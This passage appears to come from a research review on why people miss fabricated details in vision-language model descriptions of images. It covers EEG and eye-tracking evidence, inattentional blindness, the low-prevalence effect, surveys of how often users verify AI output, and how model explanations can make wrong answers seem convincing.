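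The N400 difference between caught and missed words narrowly missed significance. Before the correction, its p-value was below 0.05 in five of the seven regions. After the correction, it was 0.057 in all five. In the P600 window, where the researchers do report a difference, the uncorrected p-values were also below 0.05 in five regions, and one of these stayed below 0.05 after the correction. The finding that caught and missed words differ in the P600 but not in the N400 therefore depends on a single region.

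Delogu and colleagues explain that overlapping negative and positive components partly cancel, because the voltage at the scalp is the sum of all the processes going on at that moment. They are mainly concerned that a strong N400 can hide a P600, but the reverse also seems possible. If the late positive response to caught words begins before 550 milliseconds, it would make the N400 for those words look smaller and closer to the N400 for missed words.

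Research on ordinary text gives some indirect evidence about conflicts that readers miss. Many people read the question "After an air crash, where should the survivors be buried?" without noticing that survivors are alive. Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, recorded ERPs for errors like this and found no evidence that people unconsciously detected the ones they missed. They concluded that readers who miss such an error do not use the relevant part of the word's meaning. *Cross-linguistic variation in the neurophysiological response to semantic processing* (2014) reported a German version of the experiment, in which detected errors produced a larger N400 and a larger late positive response than missed ones. In English, detected errors produced the late response without an N400 effect.

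These results and the comparison of missed with accurate words both count against the idea of an unnoticed conflict, but they don't rule it out, because each argument depends partly on not finding an effect. The N400 results for caught fabrications also need some caution, because the text studies show that people can detect an error that fits its context without producing a larger N400.

### What seven missed fabrications can show

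Each participant missed about seven fabrications and caught 53. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the average response to missed words was about 2.7 times as noisy as the average response to caught words. After discarding bad recordings, Delogu and colleagues had an average of 18 trials per condition, and never fewer than 12. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the two best participants made only eight errors each, including false alarms, so their averages for missed fabrications may come from three or four words.

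Zhu and colleagues argue that their sample was nonetheless large enough to rule out a medium-to-large difference between missed and accurate words. They measure the difference with d_z, its average divided by its standard deviation across people, and report about 80% power to detect a d_z of 0.462. Power is the probability of a significant result when a real difference of that size exists. But a standard two-sided paired test with 27 people has only about 64% power at a d_z of 0.462. Reaching 80% would take about 39 people, or a d_z of about 0.56 with the same 27. The correction for seven regions lowers the power further.

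Even with 80% power, failing to find a difference would not show that there is none. A confidence interval is more informative. The largest of the 28 differences between missed and accurate words corresponds to a d_z of 0.37, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.76. That range includes medium-sized effects and ends just below 0.8, the conventional threshold for a large one. Noise from the small number of trials also increases the standard deviation, so a given difference in voltage produces a smaller d_z than it would with more missed words.

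Sorting the words by the participant's answer creates a further problem. Schmidt (2013) criticises studies of unconscious perception that analyse only the trials in which people reported not seeing something, arguing that this practice requires assumptions that conflict with signal detection theory. Missed fabrications raise a similar issue. They are the ones that seemed less wrong than the reader's threshold, so selecting missed trials selects the weakest impressions of wrongness.

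The estimated rates show how much this matters. Suppose that the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, with accurate sentences centred on 0 and fabricated ones on 2.04. The threshold is then at 0.85, and the average impression in each group of trials is as follows:

| Trials | Average impression of wrongness |
|---|---|
| Accurate and accepted | −0.35 |
| Missed fabrications | 0.36 |
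| Caught fabrications | 2.26 |

Readers' impression of missed fabrications is only about a quarter of the way from their impression of accepted accurate sentences to that of caught fabrications. If the brain response followed this impression, missed words would produce a response much like that to accurate ones, even though the reader had processed every word in the same way. The weak response to missed words could therefore come from a single graded process with a threshold, without a separate verification process that sometimes fails to start. An experiment with about seven missed words per person would also have little chance of detecting a response only a quarter of the usual size.

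Zhu and colleagues also trained classifiers, statistical models that try to sort words or sentences into groups from the EEG alone. They tested each classifier either on held-out data from the same person or on a person it had not been trained on. The measure is AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random item from one group above a random item from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

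| Groups to separate | AUC for single words | AUC for whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Caught and accurate | 0.80–0.94 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Missed and accurate | 0.49–0.53 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Caught and missed | 0.46–0.55 | 0.47–0.51 |

The third row makes it hard to accept the researchers' reading of the second row as further evidence that missed fabrications leave no distinctive trace in the brain. If brain responses to missed words resemble those to accurate words, a method that separates caught from accurate words should also separate caught from missed ones. Responses to missed words can't closely resemble those to both caught and accurate words when those two differ so much, so at least one of the two failures must come from the classifiers or their training data.

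A lack of data is the most likely cause of the classifiers' poor performance. In the comparison of caught and missed words, the classifiers correctly labelled between 86% and 100% of the caught ones. Together with an AUC near 0.5, this suggests that they labelled almost everything as caught. In the comparison of missed and accurate words, they recognised at most 12% of the missed ones and often none. When the researchers split one person's data into ten parts for testing, seven missed fabrications were too few to put one in each part. Training on 26 people at once provided about 180 missed fabrications, but large differences between brains then made classification harder.

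A better test would take the classifier that separates caught words from accurate ones and apply it to the missed words. The classifier would need no training on missed words, and its scores would show whether they more closely resemble caught words or accurate ones. The paper does not report this test.

The high AUC in the first row comes only from trials that the participant answered correctly, so every caught fabrication led to a "no" and every accurate sentence to a "yes". A classifier would therefore do very well by predicting the person's answer from the EEG, but the key press provides the same information a few seconds later. The researchers report that EEG identified hallucinations better than four automatic methods, with an AUC of 0.931 against 0.851 to 0.892. That advantage is of little use in a product that needs to warn people about errors they have not noticed if the signal appears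 only when they notice the error.

### Forgetting the image

A participant might also have accepted a fabrication because they no longer remembered the relevant part of the image, or had never looked at it. Nothing in that person's memory would conflict with the fabricated word, so there would be no reason to expect an unusual brain response.

Readers of the air-crash question know that survivors are alive, so their failure must lie in how they use that knowledge, whereas participants who misjudged an image description may not have had the knowledge they needed. Zhu and colleagues attribute the misses to fluent and plausible text, but they did not vary the sentences' fluency or plausibility, and the same model also wrote the accurate sentences. The false-alarm rate of about 20% fits the memory explanation, since people who remembered the images well should rarely have rejected accurate sentences.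 Some of those rejections may instead reflect disagreement about what counted as a match.

Zhu and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by asking about the same details before showing the sentence, or by leaving the image on the screen. Eye tracking during the six seconds would at least show whether participants looked in the right place. The explanation matters for interface design. Zhu and colleagues recommend interfaces that help users notice when content seems incongruous. These might help someone who remembers the picture and reads carelessly, but someone who has forgotten the picture needs to see it again.

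## Where people look and how long they take

Someone who accepts the statement "The boat is wooden" may never have looked at the hull, or may have looked at it and seen nothing wrong. Eye tracking could distinguish these cases, but there seems to be no published study of where people look while they check a VLM's text against an image. The EEG experiment measured early attention to words after the image had left the screen.

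The closest evidence on where people look comes from studies of edited photographs, AI-generated videos and medical scans. People in those studies looked for something wrong in the picture itself and had no text to check. Other studies have measured how long people take to check VLM output, but these times are hard to interpret without gaze data.

### Looking without seeing

*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) reviews "looked but failed to see" errors, in which people miss something in plain view, such as a typo in a paper or a cyclist at a junction. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) explains the three processes in the underlying model. The viewer selects part of the scene, gathers evidence about what is there, and at some point stops. A person checking the boat could fail by never selecting the hull,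 by glancing at it too briefly to judge the material, or by giving up.

People sometimes see an object but fail to report it. In Nartker and colleagues' experiments on unexpected objects, people who said they had noticed nothing unusual still did better than chance when asked which side the object was on or what colour it was. They had some evidence of the object but were too cautious to report it. People can also forget what they saw. In a driving simulator study that Nartker and colleagues describe, drivers sometimes failed to report a motorcycle they had looked at, and these failures were related to the number of head movements they made between looking and reporting.

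In the best-known demonstration, *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the last of five scans contained a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five frames. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. The other eight apparently had not, so the misses include failures to look as well as failures to recognise.

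This result applies only partly to checking a VLM's output, because nobody had asked the radiologists about gorillas, whereas a reader checking a statement about a boat knows what to look for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, notes that radiologists who notice one abnormality can become less likely to notice others. This finding may be more relevant to long descriptions, since a reader who finds one error might likewise look less hard for a second.

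### Edited photographs

Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, varied size and plausibility separately, using edited photographs rather than VLM text. Fifty-nine participants each viewed 60 images online and judged whether AI had modified them, while software estimated their gaze from a webcam.

Each photograph had an unedited version and four edited ones. The edit covered either 5–10% or 25–40% of the picture, and the new object either suited the scene or did not. For one photograph, the four edited versions replaced a dog with a cat or a toaster, or a bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard. Deng used GPT-4o to check the edits for visible flaws and regenerated those that failed, so that an implausible object would not stand out because it was badly drawn.

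Deng argues that detection has two stages. First, the edit must draw the viewer's gaze, which depends on its size. Then the viewer must recognise that something is wrong, which depends on plausibility. The table gives the coefficients from the statistical models. Corrected for twelve tests, Deng's significance threshold is a p-value of about 0.004, and only the three effects in bold meet it.

| Outcome | Implausible rather than plausible | Large rather than small | Interaction |
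|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on the edit, relative to its area | +0.160 (p = 0.411) | **−1.956 (p < 0.001)** | −0.160 (p = 0.559) |
| Correct judgment | **+0.774 (p < 0.001)** | +0.259 (p = 0.011) | +0.451 (p = 0.027) |
| Looked but failed to see | **−0.611 (p < 0.001)** | +0.229 (p = 0.026) | −0.549 (p = 0.008) |
| Response time (log), correct answers only | −0.066 (p = 0.238) | −0.012 (p = 0.838) | −0.057 (p = 0.457) |

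The second and third rows come from logistic models, so raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.2 times as high for implausible edits. The odds of a miss were about 46% lower when the viewer's gaze had reached the edited area.

Participants often looked at the edited area and still missed the edit. Their gaze reached the area in 1,381 of the 1,704 trials with an edited image. They answered correctly in 841 of the 1,704, assuming that the response-time analysis left out no correct answers, so they missed 863 edits. At least 540 of those misses (63%) came after they had looked at the edited area, because their gaze never reached it in the other 323 trials.

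However, people can look at a large edit without inspecting it, because an edit that fills a third of the picture will catch some gaze by accident. Large edits received 59.5% of viewing time and small ones 15.5%, but even random gaze would land more often on a larger area. Deng therefore divided each edit's share of viewing time by its share of the picture. Relative to their size, small edits received more attention than large ones, which is why the coefficient is negative. The data show that large edits give people more opportunity to look at them, not that they attract the eye.

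The coefficient, 1.96, also seems too large. If every edit had stayed within its size range, the reported viewing times would allow a difference of at most about 1.6 between small and large edits. Some edits were probably outside the ranges, or the averages come from a different set of trials. A better test of attraction would compare gaze on the same area with and without the edit, since people look at a dog in a photograph whether or not an edit put it there. Deng's participants also saw unedited images, but this analysis doesn't use those images.

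The plausibility result is stronger, but people may have answered "AI" either because they recognised the surfboard as an edit or because a surfboard is a strange thing to find in place of a bed. In the second case, they might have said the same about a real photograph of an odd scene. Either way, a plausible edit gave them less reason for suspicion, which fits the tentative idea that plausible substitutions, such as a candy for a pacifier, are hard to catch in VLM text.

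Webcam noise put 12.4% of gaze samples outside the image, and the software didn't record a time stamp for each sample, so Deng treated the samples as evenly spaced in time. The main models allow for differences between participants but not between images, which makes the p-values too small for judging whether the results would hold for new photographs. Deng reports that adding a term for each image changed the estimates for judgment and look-but-fail-to-see errors only marginally. But that term doesn't let the effect of plausibility vary between images, though it presumably differs between objects such as a toaster and a surfboard.

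Failures to look should be less common among people who do check the text than in this experiment, because they know from the sentence what to look for. Words beside a picture seem to influence how people look at it. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), labels giving the source of a face changed how viewers explored it, possibly because viewers looked back to see whether the face fitted the label.

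### When people know they are looking for fakes

Asking people to search for errors also changes how they look. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 participants with a laboratory device. Participants first described each of 20 five-second clips in a sentence, then said whether each of 20 others was AI-generated. Half the clips in each part were real.

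Participants looked at each spot in the AI-generated clips for less time, and made longer jumps between spots, when they were looking for fakes than when they only had to describe the clips. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a rapid search of the whole scene. In one clip, a burning stick pops a balloon while another stick in the background turns into two. Participants mostly watched the balloon when describing this clip, but when looking for fakes they spread their attention and spent more of it on the second stick. Everyone did the description task first, though, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the change.

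Participants judged 66.4% of the clips correctly, a sensitivity (d') of about 0.85. The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about whether people more often accepted fakes or rejected real clips, but d' is the same in either case. Participants' gaze barely differed between real and fake clips. The only significant difference was in pupil size, which may reflect the brightness of the clips.

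People made more fixations (pauses of the eye) on fakes they judged to be real than on fakes they caught. Every clip lasted five seconds, so the extra fixations can't come from longer viewing. Shi and colleagues suggest that viewers who were fooled kept scanning for an anomaly and never found one. It may also be that viewers who spotted the anomaly stopped searching and watched it.

In one clip, an orange ball rolls quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turns from green to brown. People who took the clip for real spent more of their time looking away from the tennis ball, which suggests that they missed the change because they were looking elsewhere. This compares attention maps for only one clip, so it can't show how often misses happen this way. It does show that even people searching for errors can look in the wrong place when something else is moving.

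### What response times leave open

Someone who accepts a claim quickly may not have checked it, or may have taken a glance that seemed sufficient. The 2.3-second median for the wooden boat fits both explanations. Someone who accepts a claim slowly may have searched and failed, been unable to settle the claim, or simply read slowly. Time limits can also hide how long a person would have kept looking. In the April study, Pang and colleagues recorded 15 seconds whenever a volunteer ran out of time.

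Averages that combine caught and missed fabrications are harder still to interpret. In their November follow-up experiment, Pang and colleagues averaged the time for all fabricated sentences from each of three versions of a VLM:

| Fabrications caught | Average response time |
|---|---|
| 60.0% | 13.15 s |
| 70.0% | 12.39 s |
| 77.2% | 11.84 s |

The average in the first row is consistent with two patterns. People may have missed errors even after a long search, for example if they took about 16.4 seconds over the fabrications they missed and 11 over those they caught. Or they may have missed errors because they accepted sentences too soon, for example if they took 8.9 seconds over the missed fabrications and 16 over the caught ones.

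Across the three rows, the average time spent on a fabrication may have depended only on whether it was caught, not on which version produced it. If so, the first two rows imply averages of about 10.1 seconds for a caught fabrication and 17.7 for a missed one. Those values predict 11.84 seconds for the third row, which is exactly what Pang and colleagues measured.

The match could be due to chance, since it rests on three averages from ten participants. Difficult sentences may also slow people down whether or not they catch the error. But if the estimate is roughly right, people usually missed these fabrications after a long look, unlike the wooden boat, which they accepted quickly.

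Deng's response times can't help here because they cover only correct answers. A different kind of experiment suggests that gaze data would add useful information. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, had 30 people choose between two AI-generated images for a text prompt, with no time limit, and rate their confidence.

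The number of times a person's gaze switched between the images distinguished confident from less confident choices with 66% accuracy. Response time did so with 58% accuracy, and always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55% of the time. Less confident people also switched more often per second, so longer trials don't fully explain the difference. The choices were preferences with no right answer, and Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't examine which parts of an image people looked at, so switching may not predict whether people miss errors.

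### Data that would separate the explanations

To find out why people accept a fabrication, researchers could mark the part of the image that settles each statement and track gaze while people check it. They would need to report times separately for caught and missed fabrications. Accurate statements about the same parts of the image would show how people look when nothing is wrong. Missed fabrications could then fall into groups like these:

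| Before accepting the statement, the person | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Answered quickly without looking at the marked area | Did not check |
| Took a long time without looking at the marked area | Searched in the wrong place |
| Glanced at the marked area | Stopped before gathering enough evidence |
| Looked at the marked area for a long time | Did not recognise the conflict, or could not settle the claim |

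For the last group, it would help to follow an acceptance of "wooden" by asking whether the hull is wood or metal and requiring an answer. If people who accepted the false claim chose correctly more often than chance, they had seen some evidence against it but hadn't trusted it enough to reject the statement. Nartker and colleagues point out that training or different incentives can change that kind of caution, whereas a perceptual failure needs a change in the display or in how people search. Highlighting the hull would help someone who never looked at it, but probably not someone who looked and couldn't tell what it was made of.

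The method would work better for some errors than for others. People can see that a sky is cloudy without looking directly at it, so a lack of fixations there wouldn't mean they hadn't checked. An invented object, such as a toy gun that isn't in the picture, has no location to mark. To reject the claim, a person may have to search everywhere the object could be, so researchers would have to measure how much of the picture the person examined.

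## How time, instructions and the rarity of errors change detection

Having 15 seconds to find one wrong word in a short statement is an unusual way to check text. Within an experiment, neither Pang and colleagues nor the EEG study *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* varied the time limit, the warning that errors were present, the length of the text, the number of claims in it, the stakes or the participants' prior knowledge. For VLM output, the effect of each has to be guessed from differences between studies. In other tasks, researchers have varied several of these conditions and have also studied in great detail how the rarity of errors affects detection.

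### Time limits

Pang and colleagues gave volunteers five more seconds for their second dataset, and the share of elusive fabrications hardly changed. The extra time may have made little difference, but the second dataset also had new images and volunteers.

A time limit should affect detection most for errors that people have to search the image to find, and much less for a claim like "the boat is wooden", which people typically accepted within a few seconds. An experiment could test this by giving the same statements to three groups, one with 5 seconds, one with 20 seconds and one with no limit.

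In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Some of the work contained silent defects, meaning errors with no visible sign of failure. Participants who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task and pause more often without typing. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, or they may have spent it dealing with the defect afterwards.

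### Knowing that errors are present

Participants in the VLM experiments were told to look for mismatches. No comparison group read the same sentences for another purpose, such as planning a trip from a photograph of a timetable, so the experiments don't measure how much that instruction raised detection.

A general warning is weaker than an instruction to search, and may do little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified images by their mix of dark and light cells. A simulated AI aid gave wrong advice about images with 60% dark cells. People working without the aid misclassified only 4% of these images, so the right answer was easy to see. With the aid, people misclassified 35% if they had not been warned that it could err and 32% if they had. The warning made more difference in the second phase, when the error rates were 24% without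 it and 15% with it. The aid gave a category rather than a description, but the result suggests that people can accept a wrong answer even when the evidence against it is plain and they know the system makes mistakes.

Seeing an error may improve detection more than hearing about one, but only briefly. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03, but it assumes the 35 tasks were independent, which they may not have been. The paper calls the evidence suggestive.

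### Longer descriptions with more claims

Pang and colleagues, like the EEG researchers, tested people on one sentence or short statement at a time, but a VLM describing a photograph may write a paragraph with twenty claims. None of these experiments measured how well people check a whole paragraph. A good test would have to vary length and number of claims separately, because they usually increase together.

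Results for single sentences may not carry over to whole paragraphs. If a paragraph makes twenty claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being fabricated, the chance that it contains at least one fabrication is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, even though fabrications are rare among individual claims. A reader who rejected 20% of accurate claims, as participants in the EEG experiment roughly did, would object to about four true claims in every such paragraph. Most readers would presumably soon start to let more claims pass.

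### Stakes and prior knowledge

The volunteers in the VLM experiments lost nothing important if they missed an error, but people say that stakes affect how they treat AI output. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed users of text models, and a quarter of them said they check output according to the likely consequences of an error.

Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, suggest that higher stakes improve detection only to a limited extent. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, an unequal distribution of rewards made people faster and more accurate at finding rare targets. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

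Prior knowledge can lead people either to check a model's output or to trust it. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use text models for tasks from their own work. The researchers often checked a claim because it conflicted with something they knew. But familiar authors and concepts also reassured them, and they often accepted summaries of papers they had not read.

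Participants sometimes knew enough to notice an error but accepted it anyway. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of a model and left it because "it kind of doesn't matter." Six of the 16 participants accepted inaccuracies they had noticed. A count of accepted errors in ordinary use would therefore include some that people had noticed and judged harmless.

The knowledge that helps people check a VLM's output is often about the particular scene. The person who took a photograph may know that the boat in it has a metal hull even if the picture doesn't show it. Researchers could measure the effect of this knowledge simply by testing the same descriptions on people who were at the scene and people who weren't.

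### The prevalence effect

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this prevalence effect in the laboratory. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants in that study missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

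Many later experiments had similar results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards answering "no target" by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not change reliably (0.13, from −0.11 to 0.37). If checking text works the same way, readers who seldom meet fabrications can tell fabricated from accurate sentences as well as readers who meet them often, but need stronger evidence before rejecting a sentence.

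The model Caruso and colleagues describe has one threshold for how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and another for how long the person searches before giving up. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute missed targets mainly to drifting attention. These explanations are compatible, since someone who expects to find nothing has less reason to concentrate.

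Smaller studies in the meta-analysis reported larger effects, which may reflect publication bias. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for inclusion. The true effect could be smaller than 1.80, but it is unlikely to be zero. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy.

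Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer:

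| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| In the laboratory, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. The rates in the table correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but a change of criterion alone would have left sensitivity the same. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, and something else about the clinic may have contributed, although the estimates are rough and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

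The criterion shifted further in experiments where people learned after each trial whether they had been right. In two studies that Caruso and colleagues describe, one on road hazards and one on blood cells, people became more cautious about reporting targets when targets were rare, but only if they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead stretched a category to include more items as it became rarer.

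VLM users seldom learn whether each answer was right, so the effect may be weaker for them than in many laboratory studies. But a fabrication they miss looks like a correct answer, so they will probably underestimate how often the model errs.

### How often errors occur in VLM experiments

Half the sentences in the EEG experiment were fabricated, as were ten out of eleven in the follow-up by Pang and colleagues. The share is about 16% in *HalDec-Bench*, which consists mostly of ordinary VLM captions. If people who check VLM output miss more errors when errors are rare, as people who search images do, the experiments overestimate the share of fabrications that people catch in everyday use.

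Some experiments come close to testing how the rarity of AI errors affects detection. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied whether a system made one, three or five errors, but measured how much people used the system, not how many errors they caught. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), Mueller, Hancock and colleagues gave people an AI aid for deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. Only 10% of the pairs were mismatches, but the aid was right about every pair, so participants had no AI errors to catch.

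Mueller and colleagues also cite an earlier face-matching experiment in which people working without an aid missed nearly 50% of mismatches when a tenth of the pairs were mismatched, and 25% when half were. Checking a caption is more like comparing two faces than like searching for a hidden object, because the person has to decide whether two things agree.

Adding more checkers may not stop rare errors from being missed. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled data in which one category was either common or rare. In one experiment where the rare category made up 10% of cases, individuals missed more than half of those cases, and combining more judgments did not lower the miss rate.

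A more promising remedy is to make errors less rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven approaches in 2007, including forcing people to respond more slowly, and only one improved detection. That approach inserted short runs of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests a related method, scattering known targets with feedback through the task. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the ones people were looking for. Planting invented objects in image descriptions might therefore do little to help people notice when a description gets an object's material wrong.

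### What share of accepted content is fabricated

A miss rate describes what happens to fabrications, but a user who has finished checking may care more about how much of the accepted text is wrong. That depends on three quantities: the prevalence p, the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f. A share pm of all sentences is fabricated and accepted, and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) is accurate and accepted. The fabricated share of accepted content is therefore

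pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Here are three invented cases with 2,000 sentences each:

| Prevalence (p) | Miss rate (m) | False-alarm rate (f) | Fabricated and accepted | Accurate and accepted | Fabricated share of accepted content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 120 | 800 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 12 | 1,520 | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 30 | 1,805 | 1.6% |

The rates in the first row are close to the estimates for the EEG experiment. The second row assumes that people check just as strictly when errors are rare. In the third row, people are more willing to accept sentences. Sensitivity is nearly the same throughout (2.0 in the first two rows and 2.2 in the third), but the criterion rises from −0.17 to 0.56.

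This more relaxed reader's detection rate, the usual measure, is 70% rather than 88%. But the reader in the second row rejects 380 true sentences to catch 88 fabrications, while the one in the third rejects only 95 to catch 70. The more relaxed approach is probably sensible for holiday photographs. If a missed fabrication could harm someone, the 18 additional misses may matter more than the 285 fewer true sentences rejected. Evans and colleagues similarly say that caution about reporting rare events is usually wise but can do harm in medical screening.

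### Why better models can make people worse checkers

As a model improves, its errors become rarer, and a reader who adjusts to this will catch a smaller share of those that remain. Trust may add to the effect. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research on automated aids showing that people depend on an aid more as it becomes more reliable, although less than its reliability would justify.

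This can happen within a single conversation. After receiving inaccurate quotations, one researcher observed by Visani Scozzi and colleagues checked a quotation against the source, found it correct, and accepted the next two without checking. The improved model may also have stopped making the errors that were easiest to see, which would lower the detection rate even if people checked as carefully as before.

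When errors become rarer, fewer can get through even if people detect a smaller share of them. In the 2005 search experiment, missed targets made up 3.5% of all displays at 50% prevalence, 1.6% at 10% and 0.3% at 1%. People missed a growing share of the targets, but the number of targets fell faster. If a model makes half as many errors, more of them get through only if the miss rate more than doubles.

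The greater danger is probably that a model's error rate varies between images. Someone who has learned from hundreds of clear photographs that a VLM is nearly always right may keep checking lightly when the next picture is dark or blurred and errors are more common. A notice that the model does worse on such pictures might not fully correct this. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, expectations about how often targets occur affect search differently when they come from experience than when they come from instructions.

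### Whether people check at all

Participants in an experiment have to check the output, but people can skip checking in ordinary use. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used text models, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% selectively and 11% never. Those who checked selectively mentioned the consequences of an error, their own knowledge of the subject and a feeling that an answer seemed strange, though that feeling wouldn't prompt them to check a plausible fabrication.

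Other surveys give quite different figures. Ryser and colleagues cite one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In a survey of people who use AI in medical work, *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) reports that 85% (51 people) dealt with hallucinations by consulting external sources. Only 37 respondents said they had encountered any hallucinations, so at least 14 of the 51 were apparently describing what they would do, or what they do as a precaution.

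Such answers probably overstate how much people check. Most people know that they are supposed to verify AI output, and "verify" can mean anything from opening the original source to deciding that an answer sounds right. People are also more likely to remember the answers they checked than the many they accepted without thinking. Ryser and colleagues showed survey participants an example of a hallucination, which may have made some of them more cautious in their answers. Some participants who said they always verified output also admitted relying uncritically on the model's summaries.

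Visani Scozzi and colleagues reduced some of these problems by watching people work. They told participants that the study was about seeking information and did not mention verification until afterwards. Nine of the 16 participants said they did not trust text models but used them because they were useful. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own research. If they never needed it, they would presumably have remembered the unchecked answer as something they had read.

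Even these observations may show more checking than people usually do. The team chose tasks that gave participants something to verify, and asked them questions while they worked. All the participants were academics, and accurate sources matter a great deal in their profession.

Researchers can also look for unchecked output in published papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) uses four large collections of papers to track citations that match no known publication, and treats the increase since text models arrived as a sign of fabricated references. Any fabricated reference in a finished paper got past people who had a professional reason to check it and could usually have done so by searching for its title.

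All this evidence comes from text models or AI tools in general. A caption is often easier to check than a text model's answer, because the image may be right beside it. People might therefore check more often, or they might feel that a quick glance is enough. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing their results from the previous round did not correct this. If VLM users are similar, many who say they check the output will believe that they do, including some who have just accepted a fabrication.

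## Explanations and reliability scores shown beside an answer

To help people who would otherwise accept an answer after a glance, an interface can show the model's reasons, mark the part of the image that supports the answer, or give a score for how reliable the answer seems. Each of these can expose an error, but can also make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

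The VLM that mistook afternoon for noon cited a clock and shadows to support its answer. These details sound like evidence to someone who can't see the photograph, but they come from the same model that got the answer wrong.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes between faithful, plausible and useful explanations. A faithful explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, a plausible one seems coherent to people, and a useful one helps them do what they are trying to do. Someone who can't see the image can judge only whether the explanation is plausible, as the noon explanation was.

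A follow-up study by He and colleagues gives an idea of what an explanation adds. Participants could not see the image and judged each answer three times: with the answer alone, after reading the model's explanation, and after seeing a score for that explanation. They could also say they were unsure. Pooling the seven versions of the study that used everyday photographs gives about 2,090 judgments at each stage:

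| What participants had seen | "Unsure" | Correct, among the other judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 71% | 59% |
| Answer and explanation | 24% | 61% |
| Answer, explanation and score | 7% | 63% |

The explanation led most undecided people to decide, but their judgments were hardly more accurate. The explanation may have helped a little, since the questions people first left undecided were probably harder. These figures don't show how many of the new judgments were acceptances. In the main study, however, people who saw an explanation but no score accepted 76% of the answers they judged, although half of the answers were wrong.

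Research on text suggests how people catch bad explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims with the help of ChatGPT. When they had only a wrong explanation and still judged correctly, they most often relied on a contradiction within it (40.7% of cases). For example, one explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. When people also had relevant passages to read, they relied on the passages in 63.5% of cases and on contradictions in 15.9%. People who can see an image can check an explanation against it in the same way. People who can't see it may find few contradictions in a fluent model's explanation.

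Changing how an explanation is presented may not help much if its content is misleading. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found that about 50 questions caused most of the errors in each version of a text-only experiment, and about 40 of these were the same across versions. Many of the questions had a plausible reply that did not answer them.

### How the two scores work

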